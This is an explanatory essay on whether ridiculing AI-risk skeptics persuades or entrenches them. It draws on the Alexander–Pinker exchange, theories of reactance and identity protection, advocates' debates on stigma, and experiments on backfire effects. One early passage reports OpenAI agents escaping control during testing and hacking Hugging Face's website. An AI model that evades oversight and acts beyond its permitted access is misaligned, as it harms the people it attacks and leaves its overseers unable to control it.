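# Does mocking skeptics of AI risk persuade them or entrench them?

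## What counts as mocking a skeptic, and what counts as persuading one

In this dispute, "AI risk" means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Some people who build AI take this possibility seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, as Futrelle (2026) reported in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation. AI-risk skeptics are people who have considered the claim that AI poses this risk and think it false or greatly overstated. They may still think AI is harmful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), for example, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI already causes harm and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse.

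People who warn about AI sometimes answer skeptics with sarcasm, insult or moral blame as well as with argument. They are also targets of hostility themselves. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social-media accounts that accuse them of running a paid influence campaign. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how such treatment affects its targets and onlookers, though far more for vaccines, climate change and conspiracy theories than for AI. Anyone applying their results to AI has to keep track of what the speaker did, who was listening, and what the researchers measured afterwards.

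### Ridicule, identity threat, moral condemnation and bluntness

Ridicule uses insult, sarcasm or satire to make a person or belief look laughable. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who warns about AI, used it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He told Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and AI-risk skeptic, that he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence.

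An identity threat implies something bad about a group or self-image that the listener values, even if it uses no rude words. Alexander went on to imagine Pinker trying to reconcile his output with his "status as one of America's top public intellectuals", which stings because of what Pinker would have to conclude about himself.

Morally condemning someone means saying they are blameworthy for holding a view or acting on it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, used the words "Deontologically Evil" in a section heading about building a thing that might kill everyone. (Deontological wrongs are wrong in themselves, whatever good results.) Mowshowitz was condemning people who build AI. A writer condemning skeptics in the same way would have to say that doubt itself is blameworthy, perhaps because it helps block regulation. Plenty of people would call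 reckless building wrong without going that far.

Plain bluntness is the comparison case: the speaker says that a claim is false and leaves the listener's character alone. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander took up the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to hype their products or to win regulation that shuts out competitors. He called all versions of it "clearly false" and gave his reasons, starting with the observation that AI experts who have no ties to the companies worry just as much. A reader who believes the theory learns that Alexander thinks it wrong, and learns almost nothing about what Alexander thinks of the reader. (Almost, because he does refer to "cynical commentators".)

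Real examples mix these. The headline over Futrelle's article calls doubters "AI Risk Deniers". English speakers know "denier" mainly from Holocaust denial and climate-change denial, so the label not only names a position but also suggests a person who refuses to face plain facts. It is an identity threat with some moral condemnation. The article itself contains a good deal of reporting. Futrelle recounts how AI agents at OpenAI escaped the company's control during a testing run and hacked the website of another tech company, Hugging Face, and how Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. A different headline would leave that reporting unchanged. Incivility is the usual word for insults, name-calling or contempt that someone adds to an argument whose content could stand without them. Because incivility can be removed without changing the content, an experimenter can show the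 same argument to some people with it and to others without it.

### Audiences and outcomes

A committed skeptic such as Marcus or Pinker has arguments, a record of public statements and a reputation that partly depends on them. The indifferent public, meaning people who have no firm view on AI risk or give it little attention, has much less to protect. An experiment on people who have barely thought about a subject is therefore weak evidence about how a committed skeptic would respond. A bystander watches an exchange without being its target, and may be a skeptic, a believer or indifferent. A speaker can fail to persuade the target and still persuade bystanders.

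Researchers can measure several things in any of these audiences:

| Outcome | What a researcher might ask or record |
|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is it that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe? |
| Confidence | How sure are you of that answer? |
| Opinion of the speaker | How honest and well informed is the writer? |
| Willingness to keep talking | Would you read more from this writer? Did you finish this piece? |
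| Sharing | Did you pass the article on? |
| Support for policy | Should the government restrict the most powerful AI systems? |

A skeptic's estimate of AI risk and their confidence in that estimate can change separately. If a message leaves the estimate the same but makes the skeptic surer of it, that would count as entrenchment, which means holding the original belief more strongly after a message than one would have without it.

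People who think less of a speaker tend to discount what the speaker says, which is called source derogation. Pinker gave a clear example when he answered a hostile critic of his book *Enlightenment Now*, in an email that the blog Why Evolution Is True published as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He wrote that the critic was "trying to make a career out of warning people" about AI, and that a book dismissing the danger therefore threatened that career. Alexander once recommended the opposite habit. In a passage preserved on the quotation page *Steven Pinker*, he told readers to treat Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and to stop worrying about whether to respect him.

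People can also agree on policy while disagreeing about the risk. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Hollis Robbins (2026) observed that Alexander and Pinker both want AI regulated and neither wants it banned, although they disagree about whether it is likely to kill anyone's grandchildren. A campaigner who cares mainly about regulation may therefore have little need to change a skeptic's estimate of extinction risk, and some reason to keep the skeptic's goodwill.

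### Four results that people confuse

Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 adults to read one of three texts, then ask them to rate the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0 to 100. One hundred people, the control group, read an article about gardening, and their answers show what people think when nobody has argued with them. Another hundred read a civil argument that AI is dangerous, and the last hundred read the same argument with a few added sentences mocking doubters. Random assignment spreads age, politics, prior doubt and everything else roughly evenly across the groups, so if the answers differ by more than luck would produce, the texts are responsible.

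If the control group averages 40 and the civil group 46, the civil argument moved people by 6 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 20 and answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within 20 points of the average. The shift is then 6/20, or 0.3 SD. Another team might use a scale from 1 to 7 with an SD of 1.5. A shift of 0.45 points on that scale is also 0.3 SD, so readers can compare the two studies.

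If the people who read the mockery also average 46 or more, the mockery cost nothing, or even helped. The other possibilities are these:

- **No effect.** They average 40, the same as the control group. The message did nothing.
- **Smaller effect.** They average 43. The message still persuaded, half as well as the civil version.
- **Backfire.** They average 36. Belief shifted in the opposite direction to the one the writer argued for, compared with the control group, here by 0.2 SD.
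- **Walked away.** Forty of the hundred quit partway through, and the sixty who finish average 46.

That last result is easy to misread because the people who finished the mocking version averaged 46, the same as readers of the civil version. But suppose the 40 who quit were mostly doubters, who would have averaged 31 if anyone had asked them. The average for all hundred would then be 0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 31 = 40, the same as the control group. In that case, the mockery drove off the people the argument was meant to persuade, and a researcher who counted only finishers would report that it did no damage.

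People also tend to say that insults "backfire" when they mean that insults persuade less well than civil arguments. Someone whose agreement rises from 40 to 43 after being mocked has still moved closer to the speaker's view. Researchers need a control group to tell the difference. If they compare only a civil version with a mocking one, they can tell that mockery did worse, but not whether it pushed people further from the speaker's view. Psychologists have long disputed how often true backfire happens.

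A study that finds no difference may also have been too small to detect one. With a hundred people per group and a standard deviation of 20, chance alone puts two groups at least 3 points apart almost 30% of the time. A gap has to be about 5.5 points to count as reliable by the usual 95% standard, so a study of that size would usually miss both the difference between 46 and 43 and a 4-point backfire. With a thousand people per group, the threshold falls below 2 points.

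### Alexander and Pinker, September to November 2026

Pinker had argued sharply against AI doomsday scenarios since *Enlightenment Now* came out in 2018. In remarks that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of the threat "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and other fields, and accused parts of the movement of having "jumped the shark". Yet Pinker (2021), in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, ranked Alexander's essays above 99% of opinion pieces in the mainstream media.

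On September 20, 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him anywhere, anytime. In a second post he accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. If Pinker did make or promote such remarks, they would be identity threats against people who warn about AI.

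Six days later Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, writing that formal debates reward zingers and "engage the psychology of dominance". He apologized for any inadvertent offense, called his admiration for Alexander immense, and said he had never called Alexander names. But he stood by calling most doomsday scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that consumes human bodies as raw material. He argued that attacking an idea differs from attacking a person, and that Alexander was taking criticism of the idea personally. The distinction is real, and a fair reader could see "preposterous" as either bluntness or ridicule. But people can take ridicule of their beliefs as ridicule of themselves, whatever the speaker intends. Alexander evidently did, since he used the word "us" in his complaint.

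Alexander replied on October 6 with the letter that contains the "Really?" passage. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth but said he had not proposed one for that purpose. "I think your public writing on this topic has been dishonorable," he wrote, adding that on a stage he could "watch you squirm". He also promised to address Pinker's arguments before impugning his honor, and began to do so at some length. Pinker had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow from animals to people to superintelligent machines. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, listed occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 on which Pinker had doubted that the models would keep improving, and cited studies that found a general factor of ability across animal species. The charge of dishonor is incivility in the strict, detachable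 sense because nothing in that reply depends on it.

Pinker (2026) published his second answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in Quillette on November 23. The magazine lists it as a 52-minute read, compared with 8 minutes for his September letter there. Pinker used Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", as the heading of the first section. Directly beneath it, he quoted a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases biological weapons and most people die within hours. He was reading Alexander's words back to him, as Alexander had wanted to do with Pinker's. He still called Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire". As Robbins quotes the piece, Pinker also dismissed estimates of the odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points" and called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", which is moral condemnation from the skeptic's side. On November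 27, Shermer (2026) released *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast episode with Pinker as the guest, again on the weakness of the arguments for doom.

So Pinker responded to public ridicule by writing much more than before and returning the ridicule. This one case can't show that the ridicule entrenched him. He had been a skeptic for eight years, so anyone would have expected him to still be one in November even if Alexander had never written to him. We also don't know how he would have responded to a civil letter. He may have written more as much because Alexander's arguments take time to answer as because Alexander insulted him. And a well-known author who answers an insult in public has reasons to concede nothing that have little to do with what he privately believes.

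There is even less evidence about the readers. Robbins, one bystander writing in character, scored the fight two and a half points to one for Pinker and complained that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what the quarrel is about. Nobody asked readers of the magazine or the blog what they believed before and after, and most had presumably already chosen the outlet that took their side. A test of the taunt's effect would randomly assign a large group of readers to Alexander's letter as published, the same letter without the remarks about honor and squirming, or an unrelated text about gardening, and then record who stopped reading.

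## Why ridicule might work and why it might fail: the theories

Some psychological theories give reason to think Alexander's taunts would make people less likely to agree with him in such a test, and others that they would make people more likely to. Each theory is a chain of steps ending in a prediction, so an experimenter can look for the step that fails.

### Why the target might resist

Reactance is the urge to resist a message that feels like pressure on one's freedom to decide. The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) describes it in four steps. People start out feeling free to make up their own minds, someone pressures them, they get angry and think of objections, and then they take their freedom back, for instance by rejecting the message or doing what it warned against. The theory also covers people without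 strong opinions. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, list the freedom to avoid taking any position among the freedoms people defend, so someone who has never thought about AI could resent a writer who implies that only a fool isn't worried.

Most of the evidence comes from commands, such as "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine" in place of "Please choose to get" one. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found that forceful wording made people angrier, with a correlation of 0.21, or a gap of a little over 0.4 SD between two groups of equal size. Angrier people were also less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23. If anger caused all of that, forceful wording would reduce persuasion by about 0.1 SD through anger, or 2 points on a 0-to-100 scale with an SD of 20. The true effect could be smaller, since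 people who already disagreed were probably angrier to begin with. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found broad support for reactance theory, though results differed a good deal between studies.

Mockery such as "Really? *Really?*" puts pressure on people without ordering them to do anything. If it still fails because of reactance, a closing line telling readers that the decision is theirs should repair some of the damage. According to the research summary in *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), such lines reduce reactance to forceful messages.

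In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017), Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, describes people's tendency to credit or dismiss evidence according to what most of their group believes. He calls this identity-protective cognition. It makes some sense, because one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends. On most risks, such as those of medical X-rays, American groups agree, so nobody has to choose between friends and evidence.

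Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues argue in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (2017) that conflict over a risk starts when members of one group use contemptuous arguments to stigmatize another. People then take positions on the risk to show loyalty to their group. The paper compares two vaccines against viruses that cause cancer. American parents accepted the hepatitis B vaccine, which health agencies had approved without fuss and which most parents heard about from a pediatrician. The HPV vaccine became a partisan dispute after its manufacturer campaigned for state laws requiring it and opponents called the vaccine a "slut shot". In the group's experiment, people who worried about immigration but not about climate change became more concerned about Zika when a story linked it to illegal immigration, and less concerned when a story linked it to global warming (Annenberg Public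 Policy Center, *Framing by Political Advocacy Groups May Jeopardize Public Understanding of Zika*).

On this theory, mocking AI-risk skeptics does little harm as long as skeptics come from every camp. But if the mockery makes doubt seem typical of one party or profession, members of that group should become more doubtful, even those who haven't been mocked themselves.

Kahan also holds that people who reason well are the most polarized, because they are best at defending what their group believes. If so, a skilled reasoner like Pinker would be especially hard to persuade. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, could not reproduce the main result behind this claim. They gave 2,355 Americans a small table of results from a study comparing cities with and without some policy, such as gun control, and asked whether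 the policy had worked. They randomly assigned which answer was correct. People got it right 9.3 percentage points more often when it suited their politics, so group loyalty did bias them. But people who were good with numbers did better than others by the same margin whether or not they liked the answer. On Kahan's account, that advantage should disappear when the answer is unwelcome.

Source derogation means dismissing a message because of who sent it. It takes less effort than arguing back because, as Fransen and colleagues explain, the reader has to judge only the sender. A sneering writer makes that judgment easier. Vargiu and colleagues (2024) point to evidence that incivility makes a speaker less credible and a message seem worse. The researcher Popan, quoted in PsyPost's *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions*, warned that mockery makes even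 good points look less rational to opponents. Readers who dismiss the speaker have only ignored an argument, so they should end up roughly where the control group is. The damage should also be limited to that speaker, so the same case should work normally if someone more polite made it a week later.

Mockery makes people lose more face when they admit a mistake. Once Alexander had written publicly that he wanted to watch Pinker squirm, any concession by Pinker would have looked like squirming. A target in that position has reason to defend his old view, and each new defense gives him more to disown if he later changes his mind. This theory predicts that he will concede less in front of an audience than in an anonymous questionnaire, and that his private estimate may change even if his published one doesn't.

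### Why onlookers might come round

The same social pressure that makes people resist can also make them give in. Fransen and colleagues describe a theory that people often go along with a message to behave appropriately and avoid disapproval. Someone who sees a skeptic laughed at learns that doubting AI risk can bring ridicule. If they care what the people laughing think of them, they may agree or at least keep quiet. Psychologists have tested the idea by having people watch someone ridicule others. The shift should be largest when people answer publicly, and smaller in people with high self-esteem, who feel less pressure to conform. A bystander who stops voicing doubts may still have them, so an advocate who notices only the silence will overestimate how many people have changed their minds.

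Mockery can also change minds without frightening anyone, by showing people what others think. Few people have time to study AI risk, so they look at how others react. In one experiment that Fransen and colleagues describe, the same message was more persuasive when people heard an audience respond to it enthusiastically. Laughter at a skeptic could similarly lead onlookers to conclude that well-informed people don't take the skeptic's view seriously and that it has low status. If so, people's anonymous answers should shift as well as their public ones. The effect should also depend on other people laughing, because a taunt that gets no laughs suggests that the speaker is in the minority. Skeptics can use mockery in the same way, as Pinker did when he said that parts of the AI-risk movement had "jumped the shark."

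Finally, jokes get attention. Fransen and colleagues cite research finding that television viewers avoid informational messages more often than entertaining ones, and an argument can't persuade people who never read it. Humor may also distract people from thinking of objections. If both are true, more people should finish and share a funny article than a serious one with the same argument, and those who find it funniest should resist it least.

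*Two Sides of the Same Quip* reports mixed evidence for that last prediction. In its April 2021 experiment, 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 read an invented social-media post from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For half of them, the post joked that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine. People who found the post funnier were less angry and had fewer negative thoughts about it. But at any given level of funniness, people who saw the joke were more hostile than people who didn't, and this effect was almost twice as large. The researchers suspected that the joke seemed flippant and disrespectful to skeptics.

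The sample was small, and the participants were young, with an average age of 24, and already liked vaccines, scoring about 6 out of 7. People also can't be randomly assigned to find a joke funny, so those who were friendlier to the message may have laughed more. The joke was also much milder than the Alexander letter. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that humor makes contempt harmless.

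### Mostly different people

Put side by side, these theories conflict less than they seem to.

| Theory | Whom it mainly concerns | Predicted result | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Targets, and anyone else who feels pushed | Anger, then less agreement, perhaps less than in the control group | Mockery lowers agreement without making people feel pushed or angry |
| Identity-protective cognition | Members of the mocked group | That group moves away from the speaker and other groups don't | Members of the group respond like everyone else |
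| Source derogation | Targets and people who share their view | A worse opinion of the speaker, with belief about where the control group is | Opinion of the speaker falls but the argument persuades just as well |
| Loss of face | Targets with a public record | Fewer public concessions, whatever happens in private | Targets concede as readily in public as anonymously |
| Conformity | Bystanders whose answers others can see | More public agreement with the mocker | Bystanders who see mockery agree no more than those who see a civil argument |
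| Low status | Indifferent bystanders | Belief shifts even in anonymous answers | It makes no difference whether anyone else laughs |
| Humor | People who would otherwise skip the subject | More people finish and share the piece | The funny version gets no more attention than the serious one |

Most of the reasons to expect ridicule to fail concern its target, while the reasons to expect it to work concern onlookers. Mockery could therefore entrench a skeptic while moving many onlookers toward the speaker's view, and this would be consistent with all of these theories. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* found a similar pattern outside the study of ridicule. Messages arguing against the terrorist group reduced support for it, but not in the audience they were meant for.

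Targets and bystanders can't be fully separated, because some bystanders are skeptics too. A reader who agrees with Pinker and sees Alexander mock him hasn't been publicly embarrassed, but may well feel insulted. Identity-protective cognition would produce the same reaction in everyone who thinks of Pinker as one of their own. So a speaker who gives up on persuading the target in order to win over the audience needs to know who is in it.

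### What AI-safety advocates argue

AI-safety advocates have debated tone at length on the forum LessWrong, though mostly tone toward AI companies and less often toward skeptics. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent advocate, started one of the longest of these debates in 2025 with his essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks that many advocates sound ashamed of what they believe, and that listeners pick up on this and conclude that the belief is shameful. He describes a dinner at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

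This applies the low-status theory to the speaker's own view, without contempt for anyone. Soares says he is asking for plain content, and that this is compatible with telling a senator he is free to disagree. He also grants that arrogance can cause backlash. He comes closer to an identity threat when he suggests asking a dismissive listener what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't.

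His case depends on the claim that embarrassment puts listeners off more than the idea of extinction does. He cites the book's reception as evidence. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky asked for endorsements, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. That is a good result for a book with that title, but most elected officials declined to comment, and nobody tried a more timid version on a second group for comparison. One critic objected that the dinner story shows which beliefs officials respond well to, but little about how to state them.

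Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, thought Soares had not gone far enough. In his reply, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize…*, he urges advocates to condemn the people who build advanced AI as evil and ostracize them, and later to offer them redemption if they blow the whistle. His targets include people who defend the industry on social media, which would include some skeptics. His best argument is that ordinary people will infer that the danger isn't real if advocates stay friendly with AI developers, because a parent who believed that someone was endangering their children would denounce that person. He adds that a decade of civil conversation with developers has not slowed them down, and that campaigns against slavery and landmines relied on stigma.

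Stigma of this kind could work without persuading anyone. A young engineer who thinks AI is safe might still turn down a job that would horrify their friends. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), Miller suggested that a backlash might reduce the risk faster than regulation. But most of the people whose approval matters to developers would have to join in. Miller believes the public is largely on his side already and only needs to realize it. The history he cites is weaker support than it looks, because he lists only movements that won. Judging whether stigma helped them would also require counting the movements that condemned their opponents and lost.

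One commenter who replied to Miller's plea was happy to call the work evil but not the worker, arguing that labeling a person makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. This is the loss-of-face argument, and it assumes that people hear a difference between "your work is evil" and "you are evil". An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that he was one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatize. He doubted that the tactic would work and said the thread, where other commenters had already brought up Adolf Eichmann, did not motivate him to talk to people who held such views. He is only one person and has an obvious interest in the matter, but he takes the risk seriously and had preordered Soares's book. If stigma puts him off, it seems unlikely to win over someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

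*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026) argues against hostility on different grounds. It warns that if people keep hearing that two groups are enemies, the groups will stop looking for deals that suit them both, and that conflict between groups with powerful AI could end in catastrophe. The post's example is a message in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The argument depends on whether such talk creates hostility or only describes it. Several commenters thought the hostility was real and that people deserve a warning about their enemies. One said, as Miller does, that advocates who are unwilling to call anyone an enemy won't be believed. Another objected to calling people evil when they merely estimate the risk differently, and said that doing so drives away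 AI researchers who might otherwise have reconsidered.

Other advocates worry more about party politics than about insults. They advise anyone who speaks publicly about AI risk to keep unrelated political opinions private, since a listener from the other party may reject the warning along with the politics. This advice applies Kahan's theory, and it is worth following only while concern about AI still crosses party lines. Miller took the opposite approach at a national conservatism conference, where he called on populists to wage holy war against AI developers, whom he described as traitors to the nation and apostates from the faith. If people respond to AI risk as they did to Zika in Kahan's experiment, a speech like that would make some conservatives more worried about AI and some liberals less worried.

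## Do corrections backfire? The disputed experiments

Some of these theories predict that people will end up further from a speaker's view than if the speaker had kept quiet. The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments that involved no mockery. Researchers showed people a false claim followed by a polite correction, and some groups came away believing the false claim more strongly. The effect almost disappeared when other researchers ran similar experiments on far more people. If a polite correction can backfire, an advocate who adds contempt has even more reason to worry.

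### Weapons in Iraq

The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler named the backfire effect in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In fall 2005 they had 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that then mentioned a CIA report, which concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States invaded and no program to make them. All the students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

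The correction seemed to help the 97 students who weren't conservative, of whom 22% agreed without it and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without it and 64% with it.

Nyhan and Reifler thought the conservatives had argued against the correction in their heads and ended up with more reasons for their old view. They doubted that distrust of the news media could explain the result, since distrust alone should have left conservatives at about 32%.

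In spring 2006 the researchers ran four more experiments on 197 students.

| Claim that the story corrected | Who was inclined to believe it | Effect of the correction on them |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| The same claim, with a simpler question (2006) | Conservatives | Belief fell |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
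| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No clear change |
| The US fought in Afghanistan for the sake of a gas pipeline | Liberals, presumably | No clear change |

Corrections backfired in two of the five experiments, and the most famous backfire did not recur when the same researchers tried again a few months later. They suggested that conservatives cared less about the war by then, or that the simpler question used the second time left less room to argue. The original question was awkward because it combined several claims, the last being that Saddam managed to "hide or destroy" his weapons. According to the correction, he had decided in the 1990s to destroy his chemical stockpiles. A student who believed the correction and read the question quickly might therefore have agreed with it, although this doesn't explain why only conservatives did so.

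The samples were also small. If about half of the 33 conservatives saw the correction, the jump from 32% to 64% comes to roughly five students, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 7% of the time. The tax-cut result, from 60 conservatives, is harder to dismiss because chance would produce it only about 2% of the time. But testing five claims and analyzing liberals and conservatives separately creates several opportunities for a fluke.

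### Fifty-two more issues

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. The issues included polarized ones on which backfire seemed most likely. Participants, recruited from a website that pays people to do small online tasks, read misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. No correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections made beliefs significantly more accurate on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

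An early draft of Wood and Porter's paper covered 36 issues and found one backfire, on Iraqi weapons. It disappeared when they asked the question in simpler words, they told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute. They also said that people are "extra happy" to accept a correction that contradicts the other side. Participants' politics therefore affected how far they moved toward a correction, but didn't make them move away from it.

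*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three experiments on contested opinions. These are a closer match for the AI risk debate than experiments about Iraq's weapons, because whether Iraq had weapons is a question of fact that people could check in an official report by 2005, while nobody can look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

The first took place in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Some of a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs from an invented academic article on whether gun control reduces gun deaths and assaults, and the rest saw no evidence. Graphs suggesting that it doesn't work reduced support for stricter laws by about 8 percentage points among people who had favored them. Graphs suggesting that it does work hardly changed anyone's support in either direction, even with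 the shooting in the news.

In Guess and Coppock's second experiment, nearly 1,200 people watched two videos about the minimum wage, either both on the same side or one from each side. Supporters of a higher minimum who saw two videos against it wanted a wage $1.70 lower than those who saw one from each side. Opponents who saw two videos in favor wanted a wage $0.60 higher, although that estimate is less certain.

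The third experiment revisited a 1979 study in which students read mixed evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime. Students on both sides reported becoming more extreme, and psychologists often cite this as proof that evidence polarizes people. But every student had read the same mixture, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock tested nearly 700 people and added groups who read two invented studies on the same side, or studies with no clear result. On a seven-point scale, belief in deterrence was about one point higher among people who read two studies supporting it than among those who read two studies against it. This was true of both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

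Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 effects that Guess and Coppock estimated ran in the direction of the evidence, though fewer than half of them were large enough individually to rule out chance. They point out that averages can hide exceptions. If 90 people move toward a speaker and 10 move away, the group as a whole has still moved closer. They also list earlier results that went the other way. In one experiment on vaccines, a correction made people who were already wary of vaccination less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler later found this again. This is probably the best surviving evidence for backfire, and it concerns people's intentions more than their beliefs.

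### Persuaded in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) uses a series of randomized experiments to explain how people can respond to evidence and still disagree for decades. People on opposite sides of politics tend to change their minds in the same direction and by roughly the same amount, so they stay about as far apart as before. His dissertation on the same subject, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), is named for the effects he found in 20 survey experiments.

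Suppose a group of AI-risk skeptics puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average, and a group of worried people puts it at 60%. Both read a good article about the danger and raise their estimates by 5 points, to 15% and 65%. The groups are as far apart as before, and the skeptics are still skeptics. Anyone who heard them argue before and after would probably conclude that the article had achieved nothing, or that the skeptics had become more entrenched. If someone is still a skeptic after a conversation, an advocate can infer very little about whether the conversation entrenched them.

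The two groups' shifts were only approximately parallel. In the minimum-wage experiment, the two videos in favor of a raise moved opponents and supporters in the same direction. On a seven-point scale, opponents moved by 0.77 points and supporters by 0.35, perhaps because supporters already averaged above 6 and had little room to go higher. Measured in dollars, supporters moved more than opponents.

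### How an unreliable question can look like backfire

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, argue that unreliable survey questions help explain why other researchers have had trouble reproducing backfire effects. A question is reliable if people give about the same answer when asked again, provided nothing has changed. Many survey questions are unreliable because people have never thought about the subject and are partly guessing.

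One false claim they tested was that Marmite, a salty British spread made from yeast extract, consists mainly of meat. Imagine 100 people whose settled belief in this claim is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. On any given day, a quarter of them happen to answer 2, half 4 and a quarter 6. A researcher asks them once, shows them a correction that has no effect, and asks again three weeks later.

In the first survey, 25 people answered 2. Three-quarters of them, about 19, will now answer 4 or 6. Another 50 people answered 4, and a quarter of them, 12 or 13, will now answer 6. In total, about 31 people's answers will be at least two points higher than before. The researcher could report that the correction backfired for nearly a third of the participants, although nobody's view has changed. Another 31 people's answers will be at least two points lower, and the average will still be 4.

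The mistake gets worse if the researcher looks only at the 25 people who started at 2, because their average rose from 2 to 4. This is regression to the mean. People selected for an unusually low answer tend to give a more typical one next time, because chance or a passing mood helped make the first answer low.

A control group that sees no correction solves the problem, because the answers of about 31 people in every 100 will rise there too. Averaging each person's answers to four questions about the same belief, each with its own random errors, also helps, because only about 4 people in 100 would then rise by two points or more. Even if a correction lowers everyone's settled belief from 4 to 2, it will seem to backfire for about 6 people in 100, who will give an answer at least two points higher than their first.

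Swire-Thompson and colleagues found much the same thing in real answers. They asked 388 Americans in one experiment and 532 in another to rate their belief in 21 false claims, mixed with 21 true ones, and to rate them again three weeks later. About half the participants learned after each rating whether the claim was true. In the first experiment, belief in a false claim rose by two points or more in about 13% of cases after a correction and in 24% of cases without one. The second experiment gave nearly the same figures. For each claim in both experiments, belief rose no more often with a correction than without one.

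The claims with the least reliable answers were the ones that most often seemed to backfire, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73. Claims that people considered important backfired no more often than trivial ones, and neither did claims that people believed strongly. Both results count against the idea that people backfire to protect beliefs they care about. But 21 claims are few for this purpose, and nobody's identity depends on Marmite. (The list did include harder subjects, such as the cause of the gender pay gap.)

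Regression to the mean can't explain what Nyhan and Reifler found in 2005, because they questioned each student once and compared two randomly assigned groups. Unreliable answers could still have contributed, since they widen chance gaps between small groups. In an earlier review of 31 studies, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that 81% of reported backfires came from single-question measures, which made up only half of all measures. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) describes a repeat of an experiment in which myth-busting about vaccines had reportedly backfired. This time the researchers used several questions for each belief and couldn't reproduce the effect.

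The same error can make a campaign look more effective than it was. Suppose an AI-safety group surveys the public, picks out the people with the lowest estimates of AI risk, shows them a video and finds that their estimates have risen. Some of that rise would have happened without the video.

### How long corrections last and what they change

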